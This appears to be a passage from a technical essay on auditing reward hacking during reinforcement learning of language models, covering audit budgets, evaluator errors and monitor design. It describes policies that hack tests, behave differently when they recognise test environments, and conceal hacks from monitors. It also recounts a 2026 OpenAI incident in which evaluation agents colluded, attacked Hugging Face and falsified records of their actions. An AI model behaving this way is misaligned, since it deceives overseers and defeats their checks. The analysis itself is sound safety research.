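Renaming one function in an output may change its suspicion score. The pass count is harder to change because it covers a whole group, and one hack raises it by only one. If the policy never solves a certain problem but hacks it 5% of the time, a group of 16 outputs contains 0.8 hacks on average. A lone hack has an advantage of 3.75 but is also among the first outputs audited. Hacks on that problem would have to become common to leave the audited region, and the audits work against them while they are still rare.

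The rule audits the groups with the fewest passes in each batch, whatever their counts are, so a hack has no fixed threshold to stay above. On an easy problem, honest passes keep a hack's group out of the audit from the start, but the hack gains little there.

Still, passing earns reward, so training always pushes the pass count up. In *Steering RL Training*, policies trained with the loophole and no intervention tried to replace the test function in about 93% of their answers. When nearly all answers pass, the pass count gives little information about where the hacks are. If all 16 outputs in a group are hacks, even auditing the whole group has no effect on training, because the same penalty for every output leaves every advantage at zero.

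The low-pass rule therefore has to act before hacking becomes widespread. With a budget of 20%, it eliminated hacking when training started from step 80, the usual starting point. In the only run that started from step 120, late hacking was 31%.

Carry-over can also work against the developer. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems with two loopholes and fitted a simulator in which outcomes on one prompt change behaviour on others. For recipes not used in fitting, the simulator predicted, with an error of 11%, the median step at which half of all outputs would be hacks. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe had an error of 24%. This supports the idea that behaviour spreads between prompts, although a good fit doesn't isolate the effect. If it does spread, rewards for hacks in unaudited groups encourage hacking elsewhere, just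 as penalties in audited groups discourage it.

### How many audits are enough

The balance between those two effects sets a minimum number of audits. In the five-group batch, the low-pass rule makes the total push negative only with more than 10 audits, or 25% of passing outputs. A lottery with the same penalty needs more than 20 audits.

In LeetCode, the low-pass rule failed at a budget of 10% and succeeded at 20%, so the minimum budget was between the two. At 20%, late hacking was 0.12% and 0.27% in two seeds, and the runs used 61–63% as many audits as at the usual budget of 33%. Going below the minimum saved almost no audits. In the first seed, the failed run at 10% used 801 audits and the successful run at 20% used about 850, because hacking kept the number of passing outputs high in the failed run.

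Das and colleagues found a similar minimum for benefit claims, below which no distribution of audits deters false claims. In training, the minimum applies when the penalty is fixed, but enlarging the correction after normalisation can make up for missing audits, as the earlier results at a 10% budget showed.

To predict before a run whether the budget is large enough, Li and colleagues propose calculating the push on hacks for about 1,000 prompts with the starting policy. They predict that late hacking will fall below 2% if the push is negative and will be at least 10% if it is positive. For the one-parameter policy, this test is the same as Becker's condition, so it also shows how well the simple model describes a real network.

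The predictions were right for 33 of 39 runs. Li and colleagues made 16 of these predictions before training began, and 13 of those were right. The other three runs ended between the two thresholds, at 2.2%, 3.4% and 7.9%. Among the 23 runs they scored without an advance prediction, the three errors all came from random audits with the heavy penalty of −11.5, where the calculated push was close to zero. The method is least reliable near the break-even point, where a developer trying to save audits would most want to use it.

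The count of 39 runs also overstates the evidence somewhat, because many of the runs repeat one design from one starting point with a different seed and so don't test the method independently. Li and colleagues also haven't compared the method with a simpler predictor. Some simple predictors are poor, though. Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate could take much longer to reach the point where half of its outputs were hacks, and that repeated runs of one recipe reached that point at different times.

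The sign of the push predicts the outcome much better than its size does. Li and colleagues designed a rule that audits only part of each group and uses past audits to estimate how many outputs to check. It made the push more negative than the low-pass rule did, but in a single run from step 120 it ended with 47.8% late hacking, compared with 31.3% under the low-pass rule. One suspected cause is noise. When several similar hacks share a group and only some are audited, it is random which ones training discourages. A separate analysis of single updates confirmed that this noise is large but couldn't show that it caused the worse result.

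### How much better targeting could be

The pass count is a crude guide to where an audit will matter. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a more exact criterion for mathematics and logic problems. Without a label, the reward for a problem comes from a majority vote among the policy's own answers. An expensive label gives the right answer. They measure the gap between the advantages computed from the vote and those computed from the true label, and label the problems where it is largest.

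In a test on mathematics with three models, this criterion beat random labelling and selection by the spread of the model's answers. Training collapsed under both of those alternatives. This result is more evidence for targeting, in a setting where errors come from a mistaken majority rather than a loophole.

The criterion requires the true labels, which the developer is trying to avoid buying. Wang and colleagues therefore train two small classifiers on the labels bought so far, one to predict whether the vote is right and one to predict the size of the gap. With labels for 20% of problems, this method consistently improved on training with the vote alone.

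Li and colleagues used the exact criterion in Countdown-Code to measure how many audits perfect foresight would save. It matched the low-pass rule on hacking and accuracy with 648 audits instead of 1,403, mainly by skipping groups in which an audit would change nothing. More than half of the low-pass rule's audits in that run were therefore avoidable in principle. A classifier trained to skip them would bring back the problem of escalation, because it would learn from past audits and could miss a new kind of hack.

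### Limits of the experiments

The results come from two environments, and in each one a single simple trick accounts for most or all of the hacking. The models are small. The 40-step runs start after hacking has appeared, so they can't show whether hacking returns later or whether a policy eventually finds hacks that the low-pass rule misses. Several comparisons, including the main test of the correction value, use only one seed.

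Li and colleagues also assume that the expensive evaluation is reliable. If an expert reviewer has a blind spot, a hack that exploits it keeps its full reward no matter where the developer audits. Under the low-pass rule, such hacks would have their largest advantage in the groups that the developer audits most thoroughly.

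## When audited outputs misrepresent the rest

A developer can learn about unaudited outputs from audited ones only if the two groups are alike and the evaluator's verdicts are right. Choosing which outputs to audit at random makes the groups alike if the developer draws the sample after the policy has finished its output, because the output can't depend on a draw that hasn't happened yet. Developers who instead look for hacks in a special test environment lose this protection if the policy can tell that environment from ordinary tasks.

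### Tests that a policy can recognise

Suppose 40% of training tasks run in a test environment that audits every output, and the rest get no audits. With the reflected penalty, the audit probability in the running example must exceed 30% to reduce hacking, so 40% is enough if the policy can't tell the two environments apart. Now suppose a cue, such as an unusual file name, appears in 80% of the test tasks and 20% of the ordinary ones.

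| | Share of tasks | Chance of an audit | Average reward of a hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 44% | 73% | −0.45 |
| Cue absent | 56% | 14% | 0.71 |

An honest attempt averages 0.4, so training discourages hacks when the cue is present and encourages them when it is absent. A policy that hacks exactly when the cue is absent does so on 56% of all tasks. The developer audits only test tasks and finds a hacking rate of 20%, but the rate on ordinary tasks is 80%. If the cue is equally accurate on test and ordinary tasks, it needs only 61% accuracy for training to encourage hacking when the cue is absent.

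This can happen even if the policy has no concept of a test. Updates reinforce hacks where audits are rare, just as they reinforce unflagged hacks under an escalation rule. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct the developer's estimate either, because ordinary tasks have no chance of being audited.

Choosing audits at random from all tasks removes the benefit a model could get from recognising a test. But the results then describe only the tasks used in training. If users later send tasks that look different, the developer has to audit some of the outputs for those tasks too.

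### When beliefs about audits matter again

An announced audit rate has no effect on gradient updates, but it may affect a language model that reasons before it acts. Such a model can pick up information about its scoring from the prompt, the environment or documents it has read. If earlier training has given it a tendency to prefer high-scoring outputs, it may use that information to work out which output is likely to score well. It then behaves like the decision-maker in audit theory while producing a single output, although updates still change it between outputs.

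Such a model acts on the audit probability it expects. In the running example with the reflected penalty, it would hack if it expected a probability below 30%, whatever the true rate. Expecting an audit can deter hacks that the policy has never tried, which updates can't do. This also strengthens Becker's case for rare, heavy penalties, because a model can respond to a penalty it has only read about, and such a penalty never adds noise to an update.

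Announcing audits without running them can deter hacking for a while. A model that expects frequent audits and never hacks gets no evidence that the audits don't exist. But outputs are sampled randomly, so the policy may occasionally hack despite expecting an audit. Each such hack receives the full reward, and the update strengthens whatever reasoning led to it. At that point, real audits provide a correction that announcements alone don't.

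### Agents that studied their own scoring

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides evidence of such reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks, and had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

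These agents expected an audit that didn't exist, and this discouraged them from the simplest way of cheating, as audit theory would predict for people who expect an inspection. Within hours they had found a shortcut to the answers the scorer checked for. But from reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, so they treated the shortcut as unusable on its own.

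Honest work could not succeed because the task was impossible, so the agents looked for ways to defeat the check instead. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. Roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all small in scale.

In Becker's model, an offender can only commit the offence or abstain. If the audited party can also falsify the evidence, expecting a stricter audit makes falsification more attractive. A developer therefore needs records that the policy can't alter. It would also help to give the policy an acceptable response to an impossible task, such as reporting that it is impossible.

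Penalties for individual agents might have had less effect than the theory suggests, because the audit models described earlier assume that each agent cares only about its own payoff. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would produce information for the others. For these experiments, recruiters sought out agents that had little of their budget left.

The incident doesn't show how much of this behaviour came from training, because it happened during an evaluation. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and analysed agents that had used the message board, so their percentages don't describe OpenAI's agents in general. In the cases they saw, the agents' reasoning about altering records was aimed at fooling the automated scorer, not people.

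### Random and systematic errors by the evaluator

Audits can also mislead when the evaluator makes mistakes. If experts accept 30% of the hacks they examine, the corrected estimate counts those hacks as correct, however many audits the developer pays for.

The damage in training depends on whether the policy can influence the mistakes. Suppose the evaluator passes a bad output with probability ρ⁺ and fails a correct one with probability ρ⁻, regardless of anything else about the output. If t is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a bad one, then

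average verdict = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × t

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant ρ⁺, the rate at which the evaluator passes bad outputs. Random errors then only multiply the expected update by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁻ is the rate at which the evaluator fails correct outputs. If ρ⁺ is 10% and ρ⁻ is 20%, J is 0.7, so the expected update points in the right direction but is 70% as long as it would be without errors. If J is negative, the evaluator is worse than chance and the expected update points in the opposite direction.

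Experiments broadly support this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic checks. In one, researchers randomly flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when it trained on clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when researchers randomly flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

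Systematic errors depend on some feature of the output, and a policy can learn to produce that feature. The three-kind example of escalation also covers this case if the expert mistakes the unflagged hacks for correct work. But here a higher minimum audit probability doesn't help, because these hacks keep their reward even if the expert reviews every output and approves them.

### Errors planted in a correct checker

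Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two types of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two language models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. The task has exact answers, so they could plant one error in a correct checker and still measure true accuracy. Each run had 500 steps of 256 outputs. With the correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

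| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false passes or false failures, at rates of 20% or 50% | Mostly a delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | Collapse |

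False failures slowed training but didn't stop it, because the models found ways around them. When the checker rejected English, the smaller model learned to answer in Chinese, and the larger one added text that confused the language detector. If an evaluator rejected every answer to some kind of question, the model would have no way around it and could learn nothing from those questions.

When the checker accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer passed by about step 50, so outputs received nearly identical rewards and the model stopped improving. The researchers then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. This led to fewer false passes at first, but final accuracy got worse, apparently because the reward pushed the model to err in that direction. An evaluator's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much it will harm training.

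The two words had different effects because different behaviour came with them. "Certainly" introduced an ordinary worked solution, whereas with "python" the model wrote code and then made up the result of running it. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training. To measure the difference, Egashira and colleagues average the true advantage of all outputs that contain a trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when this average was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear, because correct answers became more common relative to them. Calculating the average requires true verdicts, so a developer can use it to explain the effect of a known blind spot but not to find an unknown one.

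In one of their tests, which resembles an audit scheme, the correct checker replaced the faulty one at regular intervals, and the model couldn't see which checker would score its output. When the faulty checker alone caused a plateau, using the correct one every tenth step mostly turned the plateau into a delay. When the faulty checker alone caused a collapse, using the correct one every tenth step barely slowed the decline, but using it every second step prevented the collapse.

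In most cases the trigger still survived, because the model learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Every output then passed the faulty checker, so steps with that checker produced no advantages, and all further learning came from steps with the correct checker. Reliable verdicts can therefore rescue training without removing the behaviour that exploits unreliable ones.

This experiment uses artificial errors and simple arithmetic, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with AI judges whose weaknesses nobody had planted. In one run, 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a good answer. In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

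### How far to trust an expensive evaluation

More expensive evaluations can still make systematic errors. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement captures the intended problem. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. In another study, a judge without reference answers recognised 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

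There is less evidence on human evaluators, because most of this research concerns automatic checks. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged individual steps of mathematical solutions. They also report annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks. These rates are high, but they don't show whether the errors follow a pattern that a policy could learn, which matters more in training than their frequency.

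Some errors do follow a pattern but are hard to exploit because they belong to particular tasks, like the missing tests that Zhang studied.

If an expert's errors do transfer between tasks, the developer needs a second evaluator who works differently, such as one who runs the program instead of reading it. Sending that evaluator a random sample of the outputs the expert approved would let the developer estimate how many hacks the expert accepts. It is still an open question how well audits by a fallible evaluator control hacking in training. Moya and colleagues warn that inaccurate labels can weaken their correction, but they leave the problem to future work.

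### Rare, severe failures

Even with a perfect evaluator and fair random selection, an audit can miss the outputs that matter most. If each output has an independent 2% chance of being audited, a bad output has a 98% chance of going unaudited, and the chance that twenty bad outputs all go unaudited is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

| Bad outputs | Chance that all escape, 2% audits | Chance that all escape, 10% audits |
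|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% |
| 20 | 67% | 12% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 150 | 5% | Practically zero |

When 2% of outputs are audited, the first bad output caught is on average the fiftieth. These figures assume that the evaluator recognises every bad output it audits. If it recognises only half of them, the chance that all twenty bad outputs escape detection rises to 82%.

Fifty bad outputs may be tolerable when each does only a little harm. If each is a faulty program that wastes an hour of a user's time, users lose about fifty hours before the developer notices. The developer can then look for similar outputs, fix the cheap check and raise the audit rate. But if a single output deletes a customer's only copy of a database, there is a 2% chance that an audit will find it, and the audit can't restore the data.

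In the OpenAI incident, the bad behaviour was spread over many agents, which made it easy to sample. More than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of the first message. Auditing a random 2% of transcripts would have had a 64% chance of including at least one of them. The same audit rate would almost certainly have picked several of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, but by then the attack was under way. Audits could have prevented it only if someone had read the early transcripts promptly and stopped the agents.

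Rare failures are also difficult to train away. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 outputs has a 10% chance of appearing in a run of 10,240 outputs, and if it doesn't appear, training can't penalise it. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 random audits, none of which found it.

A developer can prevent more harm with the same number of audits by auditing the outputs that could do the most harm more often. If the developer measures the cheap check's errors by the harm they could cause, then under the earlier allocation rule, an output that could do a hundred times as much harm is a hundred times as likely to be audited, up to certainty. Suppose 1% of tasks give the policy access to a live system. Auditing all the outputs from those tasks and 1% of the rest means auditing only about 2% of outputs in total.

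The developer decides which tasks come with access, so the policy normally can't avoid these audits by changing its style, as it can when a suspicion score triggers them. The exception is a policy that obtains access nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did. Actions that can't be undone have to be checked before they take effect.

### Auditing when the monitor and the policy agree

A developer can get more information by asking the policy, after each task, to report any hack it used. A cheap monitor, such as an AI judge, also checks the output for hacks. The developer uses expensive evaluation whenever the report and the monitor disagree. If neither indicates a hack, the developer still audits the output with a small probability, say 2%.

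The small random audits are necessary because the monitor and the policy's own reports can miss the same hacks. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of hacks and the policy leaves 20% unreported. Then 2% of hacks escape both if these failures are independent, but 10% do if the policy leaves every hack that the monitor misses unreported. Training may well move the policy towards the second case, since hacks that neither source catches keep their reward most often.

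The random audits are a good-value way to measure hidden hacking because every output has a chance of being audited, but their precision is limited. If both sources clear 9,000 outputs in a training run and 1% of those are hacks, the developer pays for about 180 audits and expects to find two hacks at most. There is a 16% chance of finding none.

Like a low minimum audit rate under escalation, these audits can reveal hidden hacks but don't discourage them. They also provide little incentive to report hacks. Suppose an accurate report earns 1, and a report that conceals a hack earns 0 if an audit exposes it and 1 otherwise. When the monitor has missed a hack, reporting it earns 1 and concealing it earns 0.98 on average. If training applies this reward only to the report and the task reward only to the work, the average update favours honesty, but very weakly. With a margin of 0.02, training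 in the one-parameter example takes about 4,700 steps to reduce concealment from 10% to 1%, even if every task involves a hack that the monitor missed.

A model that maximizes the sum of the two rewards would conceal the hack. Admitting it triggers an audit that reduces the task reward to −1, for a total of 0, while concealing it yields 1.94 on average. Concealment yields the higher total until the audit probability exceeds two-thirds. The developer could let the model keep its task reward after admitting a hack, which would produce more honest reports but would also reward hacking in full.
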